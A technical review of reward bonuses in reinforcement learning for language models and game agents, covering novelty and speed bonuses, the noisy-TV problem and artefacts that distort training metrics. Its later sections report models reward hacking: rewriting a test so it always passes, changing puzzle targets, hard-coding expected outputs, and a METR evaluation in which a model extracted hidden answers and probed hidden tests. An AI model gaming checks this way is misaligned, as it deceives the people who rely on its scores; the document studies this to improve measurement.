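Song and colleagues adapted their bonus from the upper confidence bound (UCB), a classical method that favours options whose value is still uncertain. In a game of chance, trying an option again gives a better estimate of its average payoff. But once the checker has marked a maths answer wrong, repeating it reveals nothing more about its correctness. The plain bonus still stays positive, even for the hundredth repetition of a wrong answer. The researchers hypothesise that these repetitions hurt performance on new questions.

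They therefore tried two versions that can also discourage an answer. UCB-Mean subtracts the average bonus of the other answers in the group. UCB-Con subtracts a constant. For the harder questions the constant was 0.5, which encourages an answer on its first three appearances and discourages it after its fourth. For the MATH questions it was 1, so the bonus is never positive and only penalizes repetition. Both versions drop the bonus when every answer in a group is correct, since they would otherwise discourage the model from repeating a correct answer.

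UCB-Con found slightly fewer solutions in training than the plain bonus, though more than training without a bonus. In the tests, it had the best single-attempt result in every setting, 1.0 to 2.5 points above no bonus. But for Llama on the harder questions, the share of test questions solved at least once in 32 attempts peaked at 44.8%, compared with 47.4% without a bonus.

These results fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. As the researchers note, subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update. UCB-Con and the plain bonus therefore push the model in the same direction on average, except in groups where every answer is correct. The improvement might come from that exception, or from less noisy updates. Withholding the bonus only from answers the checker has rejected would test the hypothesis more directly.

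The Batch method penalises an answer according to how many others in its group match it, regardless of past answers. It solved fewer training questions than UCB-Con and found fewer different answers, yet its best single-attempt test score was only 0.1 to 1.4 points lower. By the end of training, the share of test questions it solved at least once in 32 attempts was 1.4 to 4.8 points higher than for training without a bonus. So wider search during training was a poor guide to which method would do better on new questions.

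The mismatch was greatest on 996 questions that Llama had failed to solve in 512 attempts each before training. UCB-Con and Batch helped more on these questions than on the easier sets, enabling Llama to solve extra questions and find more answers. But training on this set did not meaningfully improve test results, with or without a bonus.

A novelty bonus also gave no advantage in a smaller experiment with a search agent. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) added 0.1 to the reward when the agent retrieved a set of documents that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. The agent made a smaller net gain in solved problems than one rewarded only for success. The two runs used different amounts of computation, so the paper treats the result as only indicative.

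### A speed bonus for a security agent

A speed bonus might seem safer than a novelty bonus, since finishing quickly requires finishing. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* tested this on a language model with four billion parameters. An attempt earned 1 for success and −1 for failure. The speed bonus had a weight of 1 and was available only for successful attempts:

speed bonus = 1 − (rounds used / 20)

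A success in the first round therefore earned an extra 0.95, and one in the twentieth earned nothing extra. A second bonus, also only for successes, was based on latency, the time the model and its commands took to run. It had a weight of 0.1 and fell to zero as latency rose to 540 seconds.

The researchers trained the model for 1,000 steps under each of four rewards and tested it every 100 steps on held-out machines. They selected one checkpoint for each reward, mainly by its success within 20 rounds.

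| Reward | Selected step | Solved within 5 rounds | Solved within 20 rounds | Within 20 rounds at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 200 | 50% | 88% | 83% |
| With speed bonus | 400 | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| With latency bonus | 300 | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| With both | 200 | 63% | 87% | 79% |

The speed bonus made the model faster. It solved 80% of runs within five rounds, against 50% without a bonus, though the two checkpoints compared had trained for different lengths of time, which may account for some of the difference. A fairer comparison uses the two checkpoints at step 200, where the model with both bonuses solved 63% of runs within five rounds and the model with neither solved 50%.

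The speed-bonus model's held-out success later fell from 90% at its selected checkpoint to 75% at step 1,000, about where it was before reinforcement learning (76%). Its training success stayed high throughout.

The researchers blame guessing before investigating, which both models with the speed bonus often did in their first round. This is plausible because details such as names and passwords came from separate lists for training and held-out machines, so a guess that often succeeded in training had little chance on a new machine.

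Guessing could earn a larger bonus on average than investigating first. Suppose that investigating first leads to success in round 4, for a bonus of 0.80. A correct guess succeeds in round 1 and earns 0.95, while a wrong guess delays success until round 5 and earns 0.75. Guessing first is then better on average if more than a quarter of guesses are correct.

On a new machine, however, one wrong guess uses only one of 20 rounds, which can't by itself explain a large loss of success. The agents must also have recovered badly from wrong guesses, perhaps by continuing to guess. An agent that usually succeeds at once in training gets little practice at investigating. This would be lost competence rather than a wrong goal, since the agents were still trying to do what the designers wanted. The researchers observed the early guessing but don't report how much of the lost success it caused.

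### The kind of bonus or its size?

The latency bonus also rewarded efficiency, yet the model trained with only that bonus ended with the highest held-out success, 87%. The speed bonus, which rewarded using few rounds, had ten times the weight of the latency bonus, and the researchers fixed both weights in advance without trying others. We therefore can't separate the effect of the kind of bonus from the effect of its size, or conclude that rewarding low latency is safe and rewarding few rounds isn't.

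In practice, the difference in size was even larger. In a timing test before reinforcement learning, 99% of successful attempts took less than about 272 seconds. The weighted latency bonus would therefore be between 0.05 and 0.10 for nearly all successes, a spread of only 0.05. The speed bonus could separate two successes by up to 0.95, about 19 times as much. These differences carried through to the updates because this version of GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation.

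The size of the bonus would matter most late in training. Once all eight attempts on a machine succeed, they all earn the same success reward. With the speed bonus, a success in three rounds still earns 0.35 more than a success in ten rounds, so training keeps pushing the model towards speed. With the latency bonus, the push is much weaker.

The speed bonus cannot explain all of the 15-point drop in the model trained with it, because the model trained only for success also fell, from 88% to 83%. The 8-point differences between the final results are a better guide to the bonus's effect, though chance could account for part of them.

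Two papers suggest that rewarding shorter reasoning doesn't always hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks. In *Leash* (2025), a length penalty made one model's responses 16.9% shorter on tests outside its training subject, while average accuracy rose by 1.3 points. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) reports that its method made responses 51% shorter on a science test unlike the training data and had the highest accuracy of the methods compared.

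The size of a penalty and the way training applies it both seem to matter. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) warns that too large a penalty coefficient can reduce the reward for a long, correct answer almost to zero. Accuracy then collapses once answers become too short for the model to reason properly. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, attributes the accuracy lost under length penalties to poor optimisation. With a different training recipe and a simple length limit, it cut output by more than 70% and still exceeded the accuracy of earlier methods.

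These results make it less likely that every speed bonus is harmful, but they don't settle whether the security agent's bonus is. A model that writes a shorter answer can still see the whole question, while an agent that takes fewer rounds may never see the information it needs. Two more training runs would help separate the explanations, one with the speed bonus at a weight of 0.1 and one with the latency bonus at a weight of 1.

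## Do novelty bonuses improve results in games and simulated worlds?

In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that moves at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report these figures in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. They trained an agent with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same training method without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. Whether such a bonus helps in other games depends partly on which situations count as unfamiliar and for how long.

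### How to put a number on novelty

In a world with few distinct states, the designer can count visits. If the agent has visited a state n times, common choices for the bonus are 1/n and 1/√n. (The bonus for rare answers in language models, described in the previous section, uses the same square root.)

Counting fails on a video screen, because nearly every image is new. Pseudo-counts, one of the methods that Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) compared in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, replace the count with an estimate. A model assigns each image a probability ρ based on the images so far, then trains on the new image once and assigns it a higher probability ρ′. The pseudo-count is

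N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

and the bonus is 1/√N. If one more look raises an image's probability from 1% to 2%, N is 0.98 and the bonus is about 1. If the probability only rises from 1% to 1.1%, the model must already know images like it, so N is 9.9 and the bonus is 0.32.

Other bonuses use prediction error. In the simplest version, a network predicts the next screen from the current screen and the agent's action, and the bonus is the squared error. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) instead predicts a compressed description of the next screen, learned in a way that favours whatever the agent's actions affect. Random network distillation (RND) predicts a fixed random network's output for the current screen. It relies on networks making smaller errors on inputs similar to their training data, which Burda and colleagues checked with handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros,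 with a varying number of images of another digit. The more of those images they included, the smaller the predictor's error on new images of that digit.

All these bonuses are usually lifelong, meaning that they compare a situation with everything the agent has met in training. Episodic bonuses start afresh in each episode. E3B describes the current observation by a list of numbers φ and pays

b = φᵀC⁻¹φ

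where the matrix C is the sum of φφᵀ over the episode's earlier observations, plus a constant times the identity matrix. If φ simply marked which square of a grid the agent was on, this would reduce to 1/(n + constant), with n counting visits during this episode. With a constant of 1, the agent would earn 1 on its first visit to a square, 1/2 on its second and 1/3 on its third.

NovelD combines both kinds of novelty. It takes a lifelong novelty score w from random network distillation and pays for moving to a more novel observation:

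b = max(w(next) − α·w(current), 0)

The agent receives this bonus only if it hasn't already seen the next observation in that episode. With α = 0.5, moving from an observation with novelty 0.2 to one with novelty 0.6 earns 0.5, and moving back earns nothing.

### When the novelty doesn't run out

A lifelong bonus should shrink during training. A bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state, is only 0.01 on the ten-thousandth visit, so the game's own rewards gradually come to dominate. PyTorch's guide *Things to consider when debugging RL* advises engineers to check that the bonus falls during training on a single task, ideally as the task reward rises. An episodic bonus may stay constant or grow, because the agent gets better at exploring each new episode.

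Prediction error doesn't always fade. Suppose part of the screen shows a coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 every time, however long the predictor trains. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, watching coin flips forever is worth 0.1 × 0.25 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.5, more than a goal worth 1.

Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television showing random static. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. ICM should ignore static that the agent can't influence, but this protection fails if the agent has a remote control. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues put a television that the agent could control in a 3D maze. They conclude that an agent that causes the randomness can earn the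 bonus without making progress.

The problem can occur in an ordinary game. In their work on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues made the games randomly repeat the agent's previous action, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent rewarded for a model's errors in predicting what comes next learned to go back and forth between two rooms, because the model couldn't predict whether one more step would take the agent across the boundary. This agent averaged 400 points, compared with the 2,497 expected without a bonus.

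Random network distillation was meant to solve this, since the correct output for a given image never changes. But almost every image of static is new, so the predictor can keep making errors. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), agents in a 3D maze carried a television they could watch at any time, and the distillation bonus was highest when they watched it. Only one of the bonuses tested outperformed training without a bonus, and the improvement was moderate (0.9 against 0.85). That bonus combined distillation with a memory of past surprises.

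The damage can also be small. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) added a random number to what the agent observed in one room of a four-room maze. Agents with the distillation bonus spent two to four times as long in that room as agents trained with SGCRL, a goal-directed method. Their success rate fell by about 11%, but SGCRL's fell by 8%, so much of the loss may have come from the noise rather than the bonus.

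An agent can keep earning a novelty bonus from dangerous situations. Once Burda and colleagues' distillation agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. The researchers suggest that such moments are hard to reach, so they stay rare in the agent's experience and continue to earn a bonus.

### Why researchers report the score alone

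Studies of novelty bonuses usually report the game score or success rate without the bonus, because the total reward can fall while the agent improves. Suppose an agent earns 5 points and a bonus of 20 early in training, then 15 points and a bonus of 2 later. Its total reward falls from 25 to 17 while its score triples. An agent stuck in front of a noisy television has a high total reward but a poor score.

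Totals from different methods aren't comparable either. Ali Taïga and colleagues chose a bonus weight of 0.00005 for random network distillation and 0.1 for one of their pseudo-count methods, a 2,000-fold difference, because the raw bonuses have different scales.

Most Atari studies test agents on the game they trained on. Even when the reported scores exclude the bonus, they therefore show whether the bonus improves play on the training task, but give little evidence of held-out success, such as performance on new levels.

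### From one game to sixty

Burda and colleagues tested random network distillation on six games where points are hard to find, using the algorithm PPO and about two billion frames of play. Ali Taïga and colleagues later tested the same bonus, along with ICM and two kinds of pseudo-count, in a different agent called Rainbow. They kept its other settings fixed, trained for 200 million frames and averaged over five runs. Without a bonus, their agent explored only by occasionally choosing a random action. The six games appear in both studies:

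| Game | PPO | PPO with RND | Rainbow | Rainbow with RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 780 | 5,199 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 26,039 | 19,422 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,592 | 1,555 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 1,999 | 1,246 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 1,793 | 1,684 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | −5 | −2 |

In Venture, PPO scored zero without the bonus and beat the human average of 1,188 with it. Rainbow scored nearly as much without a bonus as PPO did with one, so a bonus could add little. Private Eye looks similar, though its averages are erratic. Rainbow's score there without a bonus was 12,285 halfway through training and more than twice that at the end. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow gets some of the same benefit by replaying important experiences more often, so it can learn from a rare success without repeating it.

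They first tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, as most earlier work had done, and then ran all the methods on 60 Atari games. Random network distillation finished with a higher score than the agent without a bonus in 25 games, a lower score in 34 and the same score in one. Many of these differences are tiny, but in Yars' Revenge the bonus raised the score from 44,143 to 56,794, and in Chopper Command it cut the score from 12,578 to 2,675.

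A bonus can undo earlier learning. In the racing game Enduro, the agent with the ICM bonus averaged 1,683 points after 50 million frames, 238 after 100 million and 32 after 200 million. The agent without a bonus stayed at about 2,150 throughout.

Choosing the bonus weights on five other games didn't change the overall result. Training for a billion frames didn't help on the hard games either, except with random network distillation in Montezuma's Revenge. Adding noise to the agent's network, instead of a bonus to its reward, gave more consistent improvements across the 60 games, although it did worse than most bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge.

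These agents are old, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current agent would achieve. The comparison still shows why a bonus's success in the game used to develop it is weak evidence that it will help in other games.

Novelty and game score often increase together. Burda and colleagues trained agents on a curiosity bonus alone, without the game score. One version outscored a random player in 70% of the Atari games, and another did so in 75%. In Breakout, for instance, hitting more bricks creates less predictable patterns, while losing brings back the familiar starting wall. But in some games, the curious agents did worse than random play.

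### What a bonus can't supply

The researchers behind *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* used three small tasks to separate finding information from remembering it:

- **Hidden path:** the agent has to cross a grid on an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode.
- **Cue:** the agent has to look at an object near the start, then use it to choose between two turns at a distant junction. It sees only the 3×3 squares around it, and guessing works half the time.
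- **Sequence:** the agent sees ten symbols, whatever it does, and has to repeat them in reverse.

They tested six kinds of neural network, five with memory and one without, and trained each kind with E3B, with NovelD and with no bonus. They ran each combination ten times with different random seeds. The success rates below come from separate evaluation episodes and are averages over the last fifth of the checkpoints.

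| Task and network | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue, LSTM | 50% | 98% | 94% |
| Cue, GRU | 50% | 92% | 86% |
| Cue, no memory | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| Hidden path, LSTM | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Hidden path, GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 63% | 59% |
| Hidden path, no memory | 6% | 0% | 4% |
| Sequence, LSTM | 91% | 93% | 92% |

Without a bonus, three networks did no better than guessing on the cue task. With E3B, all 30 of their runs reached at least 68%. The game doesn't reward the agent for going to look at the object, but the bonus gave it a reason to look, and remembering one object was then easy.

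The hidden path is harder to remember. E3B helped GatedDeltaNet, a newer type of network, far more than it helped the older LSTM. E3B lowered the success of the network without a memory from 6.2% to 0.2%, because visiting more squares doesn't help an agent that can't remember which ones were safe.

Both bonuses also got agents exploring again after a small penalty for wrong steps had made them stop. GatedDeltaNet's success rose from 0% to 58% with E3B and 59% with NovelD. Per step, E3B's bonus was about 2.6 times the penalty and NovelD's was only 0.3 times the penalty, so the bonus didn't have to exceed the penalty to restart exploration.

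The E3B bonus did harm when the reward already taught the agent what to remember. When agents received a reward of 0.1 for each step forward along the hidden path, RetNet, another newer network, succeeded 75% of the time without a bonus, 61% with E3B, and 78% with NovelD, which rewards only first visits. On the sequence task, where there was nothing to search for, neither bonus changed success by more than 8 percentage points.

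With ten seeds, these differences are fairly reliable for these tasks, but the study covers only three small worlds and one learning algorithm, and its main results use a single bonus weight of 0.03.

### Keeping the bonus only where it helps

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, tried to adjust the bonus's weight automatically. Their method, EIPO, looks for the policy with the highest combined reward among those that earn as much task reward as possible. Because that maximum is unknown in advance, EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone for comparison.

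The main policy's reward is (1 + α) times the task reward, plus the bonus. At α = 0 the two parts have equal weight, and at α = 4 the bonus counts one fifth as much as the task reward. If the main policy earns less task reward than the yardstick, α rises. If it earns more, α falls and the bonus counts for more again.

Chen and colleagues first tried this in a small world with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where objects appeared in new places each episode. The bonus from ordinary random network distillation drew the agent into the corridor, and that agent did worse than one trained without a bonus. With EIPO, α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, then rose after the agent had found the goal. The EIPO agent did better than the other two.

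Across 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per method and game, random network distillation had an estimated 0.49 probability of beating training on the score alone (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so the bonus was about as likely to hurt as to help. For EIPO, the probability was 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67). EIPO also had a 0.59 probability of beating a version that reduced the bonus on a fixed schedule. In Carnival, for example, more exploration late in training coincided with a jump in the score, which a fixed schedule would have prevented.

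The method's gains were less consistent with ICM than with random network distillation, possibly because its settings suit only some bonuses. On games where a bonus already helped, it scored slightly higher on average than the best ordinary version, but the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely.

Forbes and colleagues objected in 2025 that EIPO doesn't guarantee that the best policies stay the best, and that it needs extra networks and computation. Their alternative, ADOPS, uses the agent's estimates of future task reward and future bonus to change the bonus only when it would alter which actions rank best. Unlike the earlier safe conversions they tested, ADOPS outperformed plain random network distillation in Montezuma's Revenge. However, the ideal version relies on exact values, and a real agent has only estimates.

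### When is wider search worth rewarding?

A novelty bonus helps most when the agent rarely succeeds but could succeed by exploring more widely. In the game Venture, this was true of PPO but not of Rainbow, which already scored without a bonus, so a game's difficulty depends partly on the agent.

A novelty bonus doesn't always help an agent succeed at a hard game. In Pitfall!, neither PPO nor PPO with the random network distillation bonus found any positive reward. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, which has four keys and six doors, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors. It therefore has to leave easier doors shut, even though opening them brings an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus did too little to encourage saving keys, and their agent rarely finished the level.

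When an agent already succeeds often, extra exploration mostly takes time away from scoring, and the agent can get stuck indefinitely at a source of endless novelty. But a game's reputation for being easy or hard to explore doesn't reliably predict how large the bonus should be. James Bond is considered easy, yet Chen and colleagues found that a large bonus worked better there than a small one.

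## Which measurements reveal the gap and its cause?

Researchers often compare the reward on training tasks with the reward on held-out tasks. In *PIPer* (2025), a language model learned to write scripts that set up software environments, and another model judged the scripts and supplied the reward. The rewards on training and validation tasks stayed close, so the researchers concluded there was no strong overfitting.

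That is a reasonable test for overfitting, but two similar reward curves don't reveal whether success is rising, because a bonus may be just as easy to earn on new tasks. In this invented run with β = 0.5, the success check makes no errors:

| | Training, start | Training, end | Held-out, start | Held-out, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Bonus | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
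| Success | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Both rewards rise by 0.25 and stay 0.02 apart, while success drops by 10 percentage points on both sets.

*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) plots training reward beside test accuracy. In the invented run, that plot would show the drop on held-out tasks, but not that the model had also become worse on the tasks it trained on. A useful report therefore includes at least six numbers for every checkpoint: reward, bonus and success, each on training and on held-out tasks.

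### From pattern to likely cause

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward up, training success flat | The bonus | Compare with a run at β = 0 |
| Training success up, held-out success flat or down | Distribution shift | Change one test condition at a time |
| Held-out reward up, held-out success down | A bonus that transfers to new tasks without the skill | Read failed episodes with a high bonus |
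| Success check up, independent check flat | A faulty success check | Mark a sample by hand |
| Reward above success by a constant amount | A saturated bonus | Usually nothing |

Several of these patterns can occur in the same run. In the worked example from the first section, most of the rise in training reward came from the bonus, and errors in the success check contributed very little. Held-out success fell by 0.06 while training success rose, which suggests distribution shift.

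The held-out bonus, which that example left out, would help narrow down the cause. Suppose it started at 0.20, as in training, and the success check is accurate on the held-out tasks. If the bonus ended at 0.78, held-out reward rose from 0.58 to 0.81, so the agent learned to earn the bonus on both training and held-out tasks without solving more of the held-out ones. If it ended at 0.24, held-out reward fell from 0.58 to 0.54, so the agent learned to earn the bonus mainly on the training tasks. For example, an agent might escape quickly only from mazes it has memorised.

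Flat training success can also mean that the model has nothing to learn from. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) propose separate measurements for four problems that look alike on a reward curve: a split between training and held-out results, groups of answers with no useful differences in reward, a policy that has become too narrow, and unstable updates. When the reward includes a bonus, it helps to count the groups in which every answer got the same result on the success check, since these train the model on the bonus alone.

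With a novelty bonus, total reward can fall while the agent improves. PyTorch's guide suggests that if an episodic novelty bonus stays high and the task reward doesn't rise, exploring may conflict with solving the task. If a lifelong bonus has dropped to zero and the agent has learned nothing, the novelty probably ran out too soon.

### Before training

A designer can test the reward before training. Verma recommends scoring a few handmade answers, some good, some bad and some nearly right, because an error in the reward code looks just like a failure to learn.

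The set should include correct and wrong answers that the designer has padded with empty steps, a repeated last sentence or needless tool calls. Padding shouldn't raise the reward of either kind. If it does, the designer can measure how much padding a wrong answer needs to earn more reward than an unpadded correct one. Comparing wrong answers with each other is also useful, since GRPO reinforces the highest-reward answer in a group even when all of them fail.

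Answers from the untrained model are a poor substitute because they rarely contain the excess that training will encourage. This was the case in the experiments on critiques.

The designer also needs three separate sets of tasks for training, choosing checkpoints and measuring the final result. Picking the best of many checkpoints favours those that scored well by chance on the set used to pick them. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, developed their training method on one set of X-rays. They then trained three new models and computed each measure once on X-rays from patients who were in neither the training nor the development data.

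The test software has to read answers in the format the model learned. In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that a mismatch can make test scores invalid while the training curves look normal. Before each batch of runs, they tested a reference model to confirm that the software extracted its answers correctly. They also checked all 15,000 training questions for overlap with the test questions.

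### During training

The training program should log the success verdict, each bonus, and the total reward separately. Verma also records the full answer, whether it hit the length limit, whether the software failed to read it, and the tool calls. He includes the version number of the reward code so that old logs still make sense after the code changes. In one widely used training library, the reward function often receives only the model's text and the reference answer, so the designer has to extract the tool calls from the text. If full logs take too much space, Verma suggests keeping every test episode and a sample of the training episodes.

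Some methods train without an answer key, for example by rewarding the model's most common answer. Researchers who have the key can still use it for monitoring. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) defines a reward based on the true answers, in addition to the substitute rewards, to diagnose reward hacking.

Verma advises checking how much each reward term varies, because a small coefficient can be misleading. If the model succeeds in 10% of episodes, the success verdict has a standard deviation of 0.30. A term that counts tool calls, with a standard deviation of four calls and a weight of 0.1, has a standard deviation of 0.40 after weighting, so it varies more than success does.

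Answer length, step count and the number of tool calls often show how the model is earning its bonus, as length and step count did in the experiments with raw process scores. Plotting them separately for successful and failed episodes is useful because a harder task may need a longer solution. If only the failed answers are growing, the model is more likely to be padding them.

Someone should also read a sample of episodes at regular intervals, including some that received a high bonus but did not succeed. In the experiments with a judge, one model appended an easier problem to its answer, which only reading would have revealed. For game agents, PyTorch's guide recommends watching the agent play, because learning curves can hide an exploit.

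### Testing the checkpoints

The main test measures success without the bonus. The engineers can calculate the bonus afterwards from the saved episodes, which gives the other two held-out numbers. If the bonus comes from a network that learns during training, as in random network distillation, they should calculate it with a frozen copy. Otherwise, the test would make the held-out tasks more familiar to the network and lower later bonuses.

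Training and held-out tasks need the same prompts, step limits and sampling settings, so that only the tasks differ. A further test can then run the model under the conditions in which people will use it. Verma describes a model with 14 billion parameters that appeared to gain 16.7 points of accuracy under greedy decoding from training. With "thinking mode" on, in which a model reasons at length before answering, the trained model scored 23.6 points lower than the untrained one. A length limit that is too low can also mislead, because it cuts off a capable model before it reaches its answer.

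To find out whether the bonus caused a change, the engineers need a control run with β = 0 and everything else the same, including the starting model, training tasks and number of steps. Comparing the trained model only with its starting point isn't enough. Liang and colleagues trained a model with ordinary GRPO and with eight methods that select or reweight its answers, using the same 12 random seeds for each. Ordinary GRPO gained 7.76 points over the untrained model, and the average results of all nine methods differed by less than a point. Each of the eight would therefore have looked successful if compared only with the untrained model, even though none was clearly better than ordinary GRPO.

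The control run's bonus score is worth recording even though that run isn't rewarded for it. If the control scores nearly as high on the bonus as the main run, adding the bonus to the reward has barely changed the behaviour it targets. If the control scores much lower on the bonus but solves more new tasks, the bonus probably caused the main run's lower success on those tasks, provided the difference is larger than chance would produce.

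### Artefacts that look like a gap

Many training programs discard groups in which every answer receives the same reward, because they provide no learning signal for GRPO. A success rate logged only from the remaining groups can hide real progress. Suppose a model always solves 20 of 100 questions, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the other 60. Its success rate is 30%, but the logged rate is 50% because the remaining groups all come from the questions it solves half the time. If the model later always solves 60 questions, solves 20 half the time and never solves the other 20, its success rate rises to 70% but the logged rate is still 50%.

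Liang and colleagues also tested a stricter filter, which kept only groups with a success rate above 20% and below 80%. With five answers per group, every group it keeps has two or three correct answers, so training success calculated from those groups is always between 40% and 60%, however good the model is.

Filtering can also make a harmless bonus look harmful. In the example above, a control run without a bonus starts with a logged success rate of 50%. With a tidiness bonus, answers to a question the model always gets wrong can still earn different rewards, so the filter keeps those groups too. If it keeps every group, the logged success rate is 30%. The two models are equally good, but the one with the bonus appears 20 percentage points worse.

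When a model trains on several kinds of task, filtering also changes the mix. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) explains that a kind of task contributes most when the model succeeds at it only some of the time, so its share can rise and then fall even if the designer never changes the input. The researchers couldn't reconstruct the mix in their own runs because their logs didn't record which groups were discarded.

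Reordering the tasks has a similar effect. Suppose success rises from 60% to 80% on easy tasks and from 20% to 40% on hard ones, while the share of hard tasks grows from a quarter to three quarters. Training success is 50% at both the start and the end, although the model improved by 20 points on both kinds of task. Engineers can avoid all these artefacts by setting aside a fixed sample of training tasks and testing every checkpoint on it without filtering, using the same software as for the held-out tasks.

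A bonus could also seem to help or hurt depending on which held-out tests researchers average. Liang and colleagues ranked nine trained models by their average score on 12 tests of mathematics, logic and science. When they left out logic and kept mostly mathematics, the new ranking was negatively correlated with the old one (−0.33).

Another common artefact comes from measuring training success on randomly sampled answers and held-out success on greedy ones. The study of process scores by Jiaxuan Gao's team measured sampled and greedy accuracy on the same test questions. Training for success alone raised sampled accuracy by 10.3 points and greedy accuracy by 5.7. If the sampled figure had come from training tasks and the greedy one from held-out tasks, the 4.6-point difference would have looked like a growing generalisation gap.

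### When training and test share a flawed check

All six measurements can look good if the same flawed check scores both the training and the held-out tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a language model has to combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The puzzle and the test are in separate files, and the model can edit both. During training, it earned a reward for passing the test, plus a basic format bonus. A separate program checked the expression against the original puzzle, but its result never affected the reward.

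Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models this way, and two learned to cheat. They then took the models that hadn't cheated and, before reinforcement learning, trained them on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated. Two of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheated in 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak. Their true success fell as the cheating spread. New puzzles marked by the same editable test would not have revealed the problem.

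The final cheating rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 96.3% with greedy answers and 85.0% with random sampling at a temperature of 1. Nearly all of its cheating answers rewrote the test so that it always passed. A smaller model that had learned to cheat by itself had a rate of about 60% with either setting, and it always cheated by changing the target to a number it could reach. Making only the test file read-only would have stopped the larger model's method but not the smaller model's.

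A low cheating rate doesn't by itself show that the model is solving the task, either. When the researchers added a strict instruction not to tamper with the test, cheating fell below 20%, but true success fell to zero.

A model can pass a test with a wrong answer without cheating. Khalifa and colleagues also gave their models ordinary programming problems, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. Some incorrect programs passed the visible tests because the model had copied the expected outputs into the code, while others were genuine attempts with a bug that those tests missed. In both cases the success check accepts a wrong program, but the remedies differ, so the researchers used another language model to tell the two apart. Its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

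### Choosing an independent check

An independent check is useful only if it doesn't share the first check's mistakes, and two sound checks can still disagree. In the X-ray study, a model filled in a checklist of 12 possible findings from an image. A second model, which couldn't see the image, used the checklist to decide whether a sentence from a medical report was supported. The first model earned a reward when that decision was right. On new patients, the gain from training was 6.6 points when measured with the checking model used for the reward, 11.8 with a different checking model given the same checklists, and 12.6 with a simple rule.

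The format of the answers explained much of the disagreement. The image model often left findings out. During training, a program filled in these blanks as "absent", but in this test the checking models received the blanks, which some treat as "absent" and others don't. When Vosoughi and colleagues restored the training format, the gain measured by the training checker rose from 6.4 to 11.2 points (on 270 of the 273 test pairs). Before blaming a check for a disagreement, engineers should therefore run both checks on the same saved answers in the same format.

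A correct final answer also may not show that a model has the skill the designer cares about. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for six consecutive prime numbers with a given product. A model took the sixth root of the product to estimate their size, then tried nearby numbers until the product matched. It got the right answer without using the number theory the problem was meant to test. Across the leading models examined, an automatic judge found that 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers marked correct relied on such shortcuts.

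Ren and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the judge found only 61% of the shortcuts that experts identified. But their totals also imply that experts considered about a third of the solutions it flagged sound, so the judge's estimate could be too high for a model that rarely takes shortcuts. Whether a shortcut counts as a failure also depends on the purpose, since a solution that finds the six primes by a shortcut is enough for someone who only needs those primes.

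### One model, three results

Sometimes the result depends on how the evaluators score cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a person.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

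| How METR scored cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

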